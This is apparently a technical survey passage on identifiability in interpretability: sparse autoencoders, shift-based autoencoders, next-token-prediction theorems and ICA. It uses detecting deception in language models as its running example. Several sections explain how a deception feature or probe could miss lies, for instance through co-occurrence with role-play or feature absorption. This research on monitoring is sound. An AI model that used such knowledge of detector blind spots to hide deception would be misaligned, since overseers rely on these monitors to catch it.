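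The continuity condition matters if deception is a yes-or-no variable. Joshi and colleagues note that shifts with only finitely many possible values fail it. If both concepts always go from 0 to 1 when they change, then c₁ − c₂ stays fixed whenever both change, and the coordinates c₁ − c₂ and c₂ average 1.33 changes per pair, the same as the true coordinates. The condition is stricter than necessary, though. If the concepts move in opposite directions in half of the pairs that change both, the mixed coordinates average 1.5 changes per pair, more than the true ones.

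In practice, Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the entries' absolute values, because ordinary training cannot optimize the number of nonzero entries. Their proof applies only to a limit on that number.

### Results on language models

Joshi and colleagues trained SSAEs on activations from the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, at the last token of each text. They compared the SSAEs with GemmaScope, a set of SAEs that others had trained on a large general corpus, and with linear probes, which used the labels. Four of the datasets consist of word pairs, typically 100 to 200 per dataset, and the others are existing benchmarks. The scores are MCCs.

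| Dataset | SSAE | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Correlated languages | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios (gender in biographies) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The SSAE's most striking result is on the correlated languages, where it scored 0.90, against 0.77 for the probe and 0.58 for GemmaScope. These pairs are profession names translated between English and either French or German. The result shows that the method can handle correlation, but because each pair changes only one of the two concepts, it doesn't test the harder case of several concepts changing at once.

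The gender-and-language dataset does test that case. It has equal numbers of pairs that change gender alone, language alone, or both, as in the counting table. The SSAE beat GemmaScope by 0.05 on this dataset. The margin was the same on the language dataset and the gender dataset, which each vary only one concept and so leave nothing to separate, so the advantage may have little to do with the theorem. Gender and language also take only two values each in these pairs, so the shifts do not meet the continuity condition.

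The large gap on correlated languages did not carry over to a second model, Pythia-70M. On that dataset, the SSAE scored 0.71 and a pretrained SAE scored 0.70, although SAEs that Joshi and colleagues trained scored only 0.52 to 0.55. Mueller and colleagues separately tested SSAEs on generated sentences with known concepts.

The supervised probe scored well above the SSAE on sycophancy (1.00 against 0.71) and refusal (0.90 against 0.62), which are closer to deception than word pairs are. For refusal, the SSAE's lead over GemmaScope was smaller than the variation between the SSAE's own training runs. The probe's scores also call for some caution, because the MCC here measures only agreement with the dataset's labels.

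Joshi and colleagues also tested steering. They added each learned vector to an activation and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the activation for a text in which only the intended concept had changed. SSAEs did best, with the largest advantages on the gender-and-language and correlated-language datasets. A vector for switching from English to French, learned from the names of professions, also worked on words for household objects. On prompts about stereotypically male professions, a vector for gender led Gemma to write more female pronouns, and did so at lower strengths than GemmaScope's vector.

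The proof assumes that the encoder has exactly one output per varying concept. Nobody knows that number for ordinary text, so in the language-model experiments Joshi and colleagues instead used as many outputs as the activation has dimensions. In a separate test of this choice, using too many outputs rather than the correct number lowered the MCC from 0.99 to 0.70 on the gender-and-language pairs and from 0.93 to 0.69 on TruthfulQA, but made steering more accurate. Joshi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the lower scores reflect more mixing of concepts, and they conclude that the MCC alone is not a sufficient basis for comparing models.

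They chose the final layer because the theoretical case for linearity is strongest there. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, steering was most accurate at the last layer and almost as good around layers 13 to 15. That is encouraging for work on middle layers, but accurate steering doesn't establish that the assumptions hold there.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that pairs are easy to obtain, because a researcher can draw any two texts from an existing dataset. For a broad dataset, this would undo much of the benefit of working with differences. Two unrelated texts can differ in almost anything, so V would include nearly every concept in the dataset, and Assumption 2 allows no more varying concepts than the activation has dimensions. Pairs that share most of their text keep V small, but someone has to write or select them.

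## When a sparse autoencoder's features are unique

Researchers can train an ordinary SAE without pairs, using activations from any large collection of texts and assuming that each text involves only a few concepts. The SAE approximates an activation h as Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary vectors and z, called the code, lists the strength of each feature. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Other SAEs add an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. Whether the learned dictionary must contain the true concept vectors is an old question in signal processing, where the task is called dictionary learning.

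### Finding the code when the dictionary is known

Suppose we already know the dictionary D, and each activation combines at most m of its vectors. D has more vectors than dimensions, so many codes reproduce the same activation, but perhaps only one uses m features or fewer. If two different codes z and z′ that each use at most m features give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries, some set of 2m or fewer dictionary vectors must be linearly dependent. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, define the spark of a dictionary as the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of vectors. If the spark is above 2m, each activation therefore has only one code with at most m features.

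For example, let a₁ = (1, 0) stand for deception, a₂ = (0, 1) for role-play and a₃ = (1, 1)/√2 for the combination. Any two of these vectors are linearly independent, but all three together are not, so the spark is 3. The code is unique if only one feature is active at a time, but if two can be active, the activation (1, 1) equals both a₁ + a₂ and √2a₃.

In high dimensions the spark condition is easy to meet. With probability one, 4,096 randomly chosen vectors in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769, which allows up to 384 active features. But the condition guarantees uniqueness only for exact reconstruction, and real SAEs leave some error. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.995 are independent, yet they are only 0.1 apart, so a small error is enough to swap one for the other. The restricted isometry property excludes such cases. It requires that, for some δ below 1,

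(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 2m nonzero entries. Two codes with at most m active features that both reproduce an activation to within ε can then differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

Checking this property means examining every set of 2m vectors, which is infeasible for a large dictionary. The coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit vectors in the dictionary, is easier to compute. The code is unique if (2m − 1)μ < 1. However, 4,096 vectors in 768 dimensions cannot have a coherence below about 0.033, so this test cannot establish that a code with more than 15 active features is unique. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of this size with 40 active features.

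### Learning the dictionary as well

The true dictionary is usually unknown, and several dictionaries might fit the data equally well. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) derives a version of a classical theorem on this problem. Suppose the true dictionary has a spark above 2m, and every combination of m concepts occurs in the data with continuously varying strengths. Then any other model that meets the same conditions and fits the data has the same dictionary vectors, up to order and scale.

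The case m = 2 shows why. The activations of texts with deception and role-play fill the plane through a₁ and a₂. The activations of texts with deception and sarcasm fill another plane, and the two planes meet in the line along a₁, the direction of deception. If deception never occurred without role-play, only one plane would contain a₁, and the data would not determine the direction of a₁ within that plane.

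No real dataset contains every combination. With 4,096 concepts and 40 active at a time, there are about 10⁹⁶ of them.

Squires and Ravikumar derive the theorem from a general principle. If two models fit the same data, some transformation turns the concepts of one into the concepts of the other. The only remaining ambiguity comes from transformations that preserve the assumptions about both the concepts (at most m active) and the mixing (linear, with a high spark). A 45-degree rotation of deception and role-play is linear, but it would turn a text with m active concepts, including deception but not role-play, into one with m + 1, more than the assumptions allow.

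The usual SAE model leaves out the spark condition and so lacks the guarantee of uniqueness. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that the training problem has solutions with zero reconstruction loss that do not recover interpretable features.

### Two concepts that usually occur together

Suppose an SAE has one feature for deception and one for role-play, and could add a third for their combination. The table gives the number of active features with and without the third feature.

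| Text contains | Share of texts | Separate features | With a combined feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45% | 2 | 1 |
| Deception only | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Role-play only | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.0 | 0.55 |

The extra feature nearly halves the average and costs no accuracy, so a sparsity penalty favours it. The L1 penalty also falls, from 1.0 to 0.74 if a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular unit vectors and each concept has strength 1. (Their sum has length √2, so the combined feature needs a strength of only 1.41 instead of 2.)

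The deception feature now fires only when deception occurs alone, so it misses nine in ten deceptive texts. The combined feature fires on all of those and never on an honest text. Its correlation with deception is 0.90, the same as its correlation with role-play. A researcher searching the dictionary for deception would probably choose the combined feature, even though it would miss every lie told without a persona.

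The saving equals the share of texts that contain both concepts, so even independent concepts can produce one. If each occurred independently in half of all texts, the combined feature would save 0.25. If each occurred in 1% of texts, it would save only 0.0001, and an SAE with a limited number of features would do better with a feature for some other concept instead.

The table also assumes that the two concepts always have equal strength. Representing a text with one unit of deception and two of role-play takes both the combined feature and the role-play feature, which is as many as the separate features would take. So when the strengths vary separately, the combined feature no longer reduces the number of active features. It still lowers the L1 penalty, since the strengths in this example sum to 2.41 instead of 3.

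None of this contradicts the uniqueness theorem, which for two active concepts covers only dictionaries with a spark above 4. A dictionary that contains a₁, a₂ and their sum has a spark of at most 3, and ordinary SAE training does nothing to exclude such a dictionary.

### Feature absorption and splitting

Researchers see similar effects in real SAEs. In feature absorption, a general feature unexpectedly doesn't fire on some examples that fit it. For instance, a feature for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short" because "short" has its own feature. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE, such as mathematics, is replaced in a larger SAE by narrower ones, such as geometry and topology.

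Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the training objective is enough to produce both. Under an L1 penalty, an optimal feature never fires only when another feature is also active. Suppose that w₁ is the vector for deception and w₂ the vector for white lies, which are always deceptive. For any small ε,

z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ = (z₁ − εz₂)w₁ + z₂(w₂ + εw₁).

Adding a small multiple εw₁ to the white-lie vector w₂ lowers the strength of the deception feature by εz₂. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, the white-lie vector becomes longer by only about ε²/2, so the total penalty falls. If the two features have equal strengths, then at ε = 1 the deception feature has zero strength on every white lie. A detector built on that feature would miss each kind of deception that the SAE represents separately.

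Dorrell tested an optimality condition that follows from this theory in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. None of about 14 million feature pairs violated the condition on the SAE's training text, but violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code. A feature's gaps may therefore reflect the SAE's objective and training data more than how the network stores the concept.

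Dorrell also shows that an L1 penalty doesn't limit feature splitting. One vector aligned with an activation always incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two vectors that sum to it, so a large enough SAE can minimize its loss with a separate feature for every data point.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, predict that in SAEs that limit the number of active features, broad features will instead return once the dictionary is large enough. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. With 512 features, the feature that best matched the prefix "a" caught 88% to 99% of cases with the prefixes "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the best match caught only 24% to 39%, because each of these prefixes now had its own feature. With 131,072, the best match caught 93% to 98%.

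The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features per text as the largest one. Much of the splitting may therefore come from setting that number too low. The two theories are compatible because they cover different objectives. Peng and colleagues also compare only dictionaries that satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, which excludes any dictionary containing a₁, a₂ and a₁ + a₂ when several features can be active.

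When one concept always implies another, the theorem determines when each feature fires but not its exact vector. For example, a white lie is always a deception, so the vector for white lies could include the deception vector multiplied by any number within some range. A feature can therefore detect white lies correctly without its vector being the right one for steering.

### The assumptions behind the recovery theorems

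*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an SAE recovers concepts uniquely in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no text has more than one active concept. It assumes that concepts are independent and that no two of their vectors have a positive inner product. Recovery can fail when several concepts are active. In the paper's example, three concepts have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two have opposite vectors, which mostly cancel. Even with the right dictionary, the SAE recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and so ranks the wrong concept first. No encoder could do better, because the recovered strengths would have produced the same activation.

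Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a training algorithm recovers every true feature. The algorithm adjusts each feature's bias to control how often the feature fires. The proof assumes that any two concepts rarely occur together and that their vectors are nearly perpendicular. The example above breaks the first assumption, because role-play accompanies 90% of deceptive texts.

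Nelson and colleagues allow frequent co-occurrence, but they prove results about identifiability, which they define as near agreement between two training runs on unlimited data, whether or not the runs match the true features. They first show that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still disagree about which features are active. If a dictionary has four vectors in one plane, any activation in that plane is a combination of two of them and also of the other two, so one SAE could use the first pair and the other SAE the second.

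Their positive theorem requires the near-isometry condition only for sets of features that occur in the data, specifically the union of the features active in any two texts. It also requires that no two features always occur together and that strengths vary continuously. If two SAEs meet these conditions and have low reconstruction error on almost every input, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree up to order and sign. (The original condition on strengths was too weak. Nelson and colleagues found and repaired the mistake while formalizing the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.)

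| Result | How concepts occur | Dictionary vectors | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and Ravikumar | Every combination of m | Spark above 2m | True dictionary, up to order and scale |
| Cui and colleagues | Independently, almost never together | No positive inner products | True features |
| Chen and colleagues | Rarely together | Nearly perpendicular | True features, with their algorithm |
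| Nelson and colleagues | Each pair sometimes apart | Near-isometry on observed sets | Two runs nearly agree |
| Peng and colleagues | Each pair sometimes apart | Lower isometry bound | The most common true features |

In the example, deception and role-play sometimes occur separately, so they can satisfy the conditions on pairs in the last two rows. Peng and colleagues' theorem is more useful for finding the true concepts, but its guarantee is limited to common ones. For a dictionary of m features, it guarantees recovery of a concept only if the concept's frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all concepts outside the m most common. If the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed concepts grows only as the square root of m, which is 362 when m is 131,072. SAEs recovered many more concepts in the paper's simulations, but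 deception is presumably rare in ordinary text.

### Agreement between training runs

Researchers cannot compare an SAE's features with the true concepts of a language model, but they can train a second SAE with a different random seed and compare the two. The usual method pairs their features one to one to maximize the cosine similarities between their dictionary vectors. Many studies count a pair as a match if its cosine similarity is above 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter test, in which the encoder vectors must give the same pairing and pass the same threshold.

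Nelson and colleagues also compared the codes. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They measured the overlap between the sets of active features as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Mean cosine of dictionary vectors | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
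| TopK with negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Same, with a near-isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Same, with a multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two standard SAEs share about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical input, even though their dictionaries look similar. Allowing negative strengths raised the shared number to about 31. The multi-step encoder gave the best reconstruction and the worst agreement, although it reached an overlap of 0.997 on simulated data with random dictionary vectors. Nelson and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the difficulty of optimization. Another possibility is that real activations are not sparse sums of fixed vectors.

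Wang and colleagues tried to improve agreement between seeds by ordering the features. Their ordered SAE must reconstruct activations from the first feature alone, from the first two, and so on, which puts the most useful features first. If the spark condition holds, the best solution is unique, including the order of its features. On simulated data with 100 true vectors, ordering raised the mean cosine between seeds from 0.572 to 0.664, and the mean cosine with the true vectors from 0.479 to 0.814. On Gemma-2-2B, early features agreed better across seeds than in Matryoshka SAEs (a related design that orders features only in groups), but average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower.

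In the simulation, the SAEs' agreement with one another also differed from their similarity to the true dictionary. The standard SAEs resembled one another more than they resembled the true dictionary, which suggests that they shared some mistakes. The ordered SAEs' agreement of 0.664 is close to the square of their 0.814 similarity to the true dictionary, about what one would expect if each run's errors were independent.

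Given the co-occurrence example, we should expect autoencoders trained from different seeds to share mistakes. They have the same data and sparsity penalty, so they could all learn the combined feature and agree on it perfectly. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of two conflicting dictionaries must be wrong.

Features that vary between training seeds aren't always noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unstable features had little individual effect on reconstruction or prediction and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But in a simulation, and apparently in real models too, autoencoders trained with different seeds learned the same low-dimensional subspace and divided it into features differently. If deception and role-play shared such a subspace, each autoencoder would recover it, but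 the direction for deception would differ between them.

Two features may have different effects even when their directions closely match. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many also have the same effect on the network's output.

Changing the training data is a harder test than changing the seed, because a combined feature improves sparsity most when its concepts often occur together, which depends on the data. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that pairs of SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was at most 15%. The collections came from different sources, such as Wikipedia and other sites, but were not chosen to separate particular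 concepts. To test a deception feature this way, a researcher would need collections in which deception accompanies role-play at very different rates.

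## What next-token prediction fixes about a model's representation

An SAE analyses a trained network. Other theorems are about the network itself. They establish which properties of its representation follow from its predictions and which could differ in another model that predicts equally well.

A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x), the activation at its final layer. It also stores a vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is

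p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens removes the sum, so

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The predictions therefore determine the inner product of f(x) with every difference of token vectors, and nothing more about f(x).

### Models with the same predictions

Roeder and colleagues compare two models that make identical predictions and have the same number of dimensions, d. Choose d + 1 tokens and subtract the first token's vector from each of the others. Let the d differences be the columns of a matrix L in one model and L′ in the other. The log ratios agree for every text, so

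L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).

If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every text. Roeder and colleagues call the invertibility requirement the diversity condition.

Language models should meet this condition easily. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, and any 768 randomly initialized token vectors are almost certainly linearly independent. A network trained only to label texts as deceptive or honest would not meet it, because predictions over two labels fix a single number per text, and the rest of a 768-dimensional representation could be anything.

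Roeder and colleagues tested the result on four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. After the best linear alignment, the models' final layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers did. This is only indirect support, since models of different sizes do not make identical predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models' representations can remain dissimilar even as the KL divergence, the usual measure of the difference between their predictions, approaches zero. In the paper's construction, both models become almost certain of the same next token for each text, so their predictions converge.

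Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, drop both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. Suppose f(x) has three coordinates, but all the token vectors have the same third coordinate. Then the third coordinate of f(x) never affects a prediction. One model could use it to store whether the text is deceptive and another to store the square of the text's length, and nobody could tell the models apart by their outputs. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when invertible linear maps relate the parts of f and g that affect those predictions. The rest of f can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

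### The "all or none" theorem

This result helps explain why researchers find linear structure in so many models. Take a text s and a query q, such as "Is the text written in English?". Marconato and colleagues say that a model represents the query linearly if there are a matrix A_q and a vector a_q such that, for every text s,

f(s, q) = A_q f(s) + a_q,

where f(s, q) is the representation of the text followed by the query. The equation has to hold only in the directions that matter for the reply, such as the difference between "yes" and "no". The log-odds of "yes" are then a linear function of f(s), so a linear probe on the text alone can predict how the model would answer.

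Now take a second model with the same predictions, and suppose that f′ = Bf for an invertible matrix B. Multiplying the equation by B gives

f′(s, q) = (BA_qB⁻¹)f′(s) + Ba_q,

so the second model represents the query linearly too. Either all models with these predictions have the property or none does. The general theorem adds the condition that the property depends only on the parts of f and g that affect predictions.

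For a query such as "Is the speaker lying?", the probe would reproduce the model's own answer. If the model answers "yes" for honest role-play, so does the probe. The theorem makes no assumptions about latent variables, and Marconato and colleagues point out that their definitions apply equally well to strings of random characters. The theorem also doesn't establish which queries fall under "all" and which under "none".

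Models often have more linear structure than the theory requires. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Without the diversity condition, models that make the same predictions need to share this property only in the part of the space that affects their outputs, but researchers see it in plots of the whole space. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold, or that the architecture or training algorithm may favour some of the equivalent models over others. They also note that a softmax gives every sequence a positive probability, so no model of this form can exactly match real text, where many sequences never occur.

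### Predictions do not fix angles

The linear map between equivalent models need not preserve angles. For any invertible matrix M, replace f(x) by Mf(x) and g(y) by M⁻ᵀg(y), where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of M. Every inner product stays the same, because

(Mf)·(M⁻ᵀg) = fᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀg = f·g.

Suppose that deception has the vector a₁ = (1, 0) in the original model and role-play has a₂ = (0, 1). These vectors are perpendicular. Take

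M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

In the new model, a₁ is still (1, 0) but a₂ is now (1, 1), and the cosine of the angle between them is 1/√2, or about 0.71. No prediction has changed. For instance, a text with f = (2, 1) and a token with g = (3, 1) have an inner product of 7. Their new vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −2), which also have an inner product of 7.

The vectors used to read the two concepts change differently. They were also (1, 0) and (0, 1), but they transform like token vectors, so they become (1, −1) and (0, 1), with a cosine of −0.71. Someone who compares steering vectors in the new model would think deception and role-play are closely related, while someone who compares perfect probes would think they are opposed. In the original model, both cosines are zero.

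The cosine between a deception vector and a role-play vector is weak evidence about how the concepts are related, because one could choose M to make any two linearly independent vectors perpendicular or nearly parallel. M can also change a dictionary's coherence and near-isometry constants, which appear in some of the conditions for unique SAE features. It doesn't change the dictionary's spark, which depends only on which sets of its vectors are linearly independent.

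Even so, unrelated concepts often have almost perpendicular vectors in real models. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this surprising, because the training objective does not determine the ordinary Euclidean inner product. As an explanation, it proposes that a concept's two vectors, one in the space of texts and one in the space of tokens, tend to be long and closely aligned. Fitting the training data often requires their inner products with other concepts' vectors to be small, so the vectors of different concepts end up nearly perpendicular. The paper adds that the conditions for this can fail in practice.

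### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a way to choose the angles. They study binary concepts that can change with a single word, such as male and female or English and French. Two concepts are causally separable if each can take either value regardless of the other. A causal inner product is one that makes the token-space vectors of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Their concrete choice is

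⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, counting every token in the vocabulary once.

The causal inner product is the same in all models related by a change of basis. Suppose the token vectors in the original model have identity covariance. In the new model, the inverse covariance is then [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. The token-space vectors for the two concepts are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and their causal inner product is 0, as it was before the change. Multiplying (1, −1) by the inverse covariance gives (1, 0), the correct steering vector for deception in the new model. Park and colleagues use this relation to construct probes and steering vectors from the same word pairs.

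The formula assumes that, for a token chosen at random from the vocabulary, the scores on two causally separable concepts are statistically independent. If a larger share of French tokens than English tokens were masculine, the formula would give the wrong angle between language and gender. Deception and role-play are causally separable because either can occur without the other, but there is little reason to expect the vocabulary to show how a network separates them.

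Deception also lacks suitable word pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Even simple pairs can be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender but also in first letter and in rank as playing cards. Nguyen and Leng instead average the normalized differences between activations on contrasting prompts. This extends the approach to concepts such as truthfulness, but it has the same weakness as an ordinary difference of means.

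The evidence for the causal inner product also has a problem. Park and colleagues found that causally separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under it, but random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that this weakens the original claim. The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it should not.

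Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, therefore focused on the exceptions. They estimated directions for 28 contrasts between pairs of European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most contrasts that did not share a language were nearly perpendicular, and the larger overlaps matched known relationships between languages, a match that chance alone would not produce. A similar test for deception would need an independent prediction of which concepts should overlap with it.

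### Representations as evidence about concepts

The results so far compare models with one another. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relate a model's representation to latent variables behind the text. They assume that a set of discrete concepts c generates both the text x and the next token y, and they allow the concepts to depend on one another in any way. For a model that predicts perfectly, they derive

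f(x) ≈ Aℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists log p(c = cᵢ | x) for every possible combination of concept values. These are log-posteriors, the logarithms of the probabilities that an ideal reader would assign after seeing the text.

Besides diversity, the approximation also requires that the text and next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the tokens used in the proof have only slightly different implications for the concepts. The last condition is in some tension with the conclusion, because the matrix A is built from the differences p(cᵢ | y_j) − p(cᵢ | y₀), which the condition requires to be small. Tokens that satisfy it easily therefore carry little information about the concepts.

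A representation of the evidence for a concept also differs from a representation of the concept itself, because it responds to the concept's correlates. Suppose that half of all texts are deceptive, and that role-play occurs in 90% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the others. If a text clearly contains role-play but offers no other clue about deception, the probability of deception is 0.9 and the log-odds are 2.2. Without role-play, the log-odds are −2.2. A feature that equalled the log-odds of deception would summarize the evidence correctly, but it would rise by 4.4 when role-play appeared, even if the speaker was honest.

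The effect disappears, and the approximation is best, when the text is enough to determine whether the speaker is deceptive. But Liu and colleagues give a speaker's intent as an example of something that may not be visible in the text, so deception is one of the concepts for which their conditions are least plausible.

The result also does not identify each concept separately. Twelve yes-or-no concepts have 4,096 combinations of values, so ℓ(x) can easily have more entries than f(x). In that case, many different lists of log-posteriors would give the same representation.

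### Experiments on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem using 27 binary contrasts from Park and colleagues, each intended to change a single concept. For each contrast, they computed the difference between the two representations and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two. They took the inner product of every normalized difference vector with every normalized classifier vector. If each classifier aligns with its own concept and no others, the 27 × 27 table of inner products should be close to the identity matrix. It was in models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families.

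This test is fairly easy to pass. Each classifier learned from the same contrast that supplied its difference vector, which makes large values on the diagonal more likely. High dimensionality makes small values more likely off the diagonal, as it did for the causal inner product. If a contrast also changed a correlate of the concept, its difference vector and classifier could both include that correlate and still agree.

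They also used the classifiers to evaluate SAEs. For each concept, they found the SAE feature that correlated best with the classifier's estimated probability. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four kinds of SAE they trained, on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Because the classifier is the standard, a high correlation would show agreement with a supervised probe, including any of the probe's mistakes.

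Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, turn the theory into an unsupervised method called ConCA. They assume that the text almost determines all the concepts, and derive a simpler approximation in which f(x) is a linear mixture of the log-posteriors of individual concepts. ConCA tries to recover these log-posteriors from f(x). Liu and colleagues describe this problem as ill-posed, because many solutions reproduce the same activations.

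ConCA chooses among the solutions by assuming that few concepts are present in any one text. Its features represent log-posteriors, and a log-posterior of zero means that the concept is certainly present. ConCA therefore penalizes an approximate exponential of each feature, which serves as a probability, instead of pushing the features themselves toward zero as an SAE would. The encoder is linear except for a normalization step or similar measure to reduce overfitting.

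On the 27 contrasts, the best version of ConCA had average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 with the supervised classifiers, against 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. The comparison covered three sizes of Pythia and small Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. Liu and colleagues also used 113 datasets to train classifiers on the features from few examples. ConCA often scored higher than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. ConCA also did better in nearly all of eight further tests in which the data changed between training and evaluation.

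The argument for ConCA's uniqueness comes from sparse dictionary learning theory, so ConCA may struggle, as SAEs do, with concepts that usually occur together. None of the experiments tested this, because the contrasts were designed to change one concept at a time.

### Intermediate layers and ICA

Researchers often train deception probes on middle layers, where f does not feed directly into the softmax. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to these layers in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. They use "statistical identifiability" for agreement between training runs and "structural identifiability" for agreement with the true latent variables.

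Their first theorem assumes that training determines the network's outputs and that the function from the chosen layer to the output locally stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two training runs then have the same representation up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most √(2L + L²) times constants that do not depend on the model. The agreement is exact if L is 0, but the square root is 0.14 if L is 0.01 and 0.46 if L is 0.1.

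This assumption excludes the matrix M used above, which stretches some distances by a factor of 1.62 and shrinks others by the same factor. It also requires texts with clearly different activations to have clearly different outputs, so a middle layer could hold little information that doesn't affect the output. If the output is the next token, this would rule out a language model storing an intention that affects only a much later word. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to test, but cite evidence that common training techniques push networks towards it.

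A second theorem applies when two runs' representations agree approximately up to a linear map. Rescaling each representation to uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1 leaves approximately a rotation between them. Linear ICA removes this rotation, so the representations agree approximately up to the order and sign of their coordinates.

Nelson and colleagues compared two training runs of Pythia-160M by measuring the average distance between matched representations as a fraction of the representation's overall width. The table also shows the pair of models for which ICA worked best, two masked autoencoders (networks that learn to reconstruct hidden parts of their input).

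| Alignment | Pythia-160M | Masked autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Best reordering of coordinates | 0.219 | 0.197 |
| ICA in each model | 0.202 | 0.145 |
| Best rigid alignment | 0.150 | 0.109 |
| Best linear alignment | 0.131 | 0.036 |

Unlike ICA, the rigid and linear alignments use matched examples from both models. In Pythia, ICA improved on reordering only 25% as much as the best rigid alignment did, compared with 59% in the autoencoders. So ICA may not find the same axes in two language models even if their representations are nearly equivalent.

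Finding the true latent variables takes stronger assumptions. The variables must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that generates the data must roughly preserve distances, and the network must reconstruct its input perfectly. If deception and role-play are correlated, they violate the independence assumption, and every training run could produce the spurious ICA solution described earlier, with c₂ − 0.8c₁ in place of role-play.

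The approach can work well when the unwanted variation is more nearly independent of the target. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to a network trained on microscope images of cells, in which differences between laboratory plates can hide biological effects. They trained classifiers to detect whether a particular gene had been altered, and tested them on new plates. For the gene MTOR, the average AUROC was 0.663 with the original representation, 0.690 after rescaling, 0.705 after ICA, and 0.679 with a random rotation in place of ICA. Laboratories can reduce the dependence between plate and treatment by spreading treatments across plates, but no one balances internet text so that role-play is equally common in honest and deceptive passages.

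### Working with one fixed network

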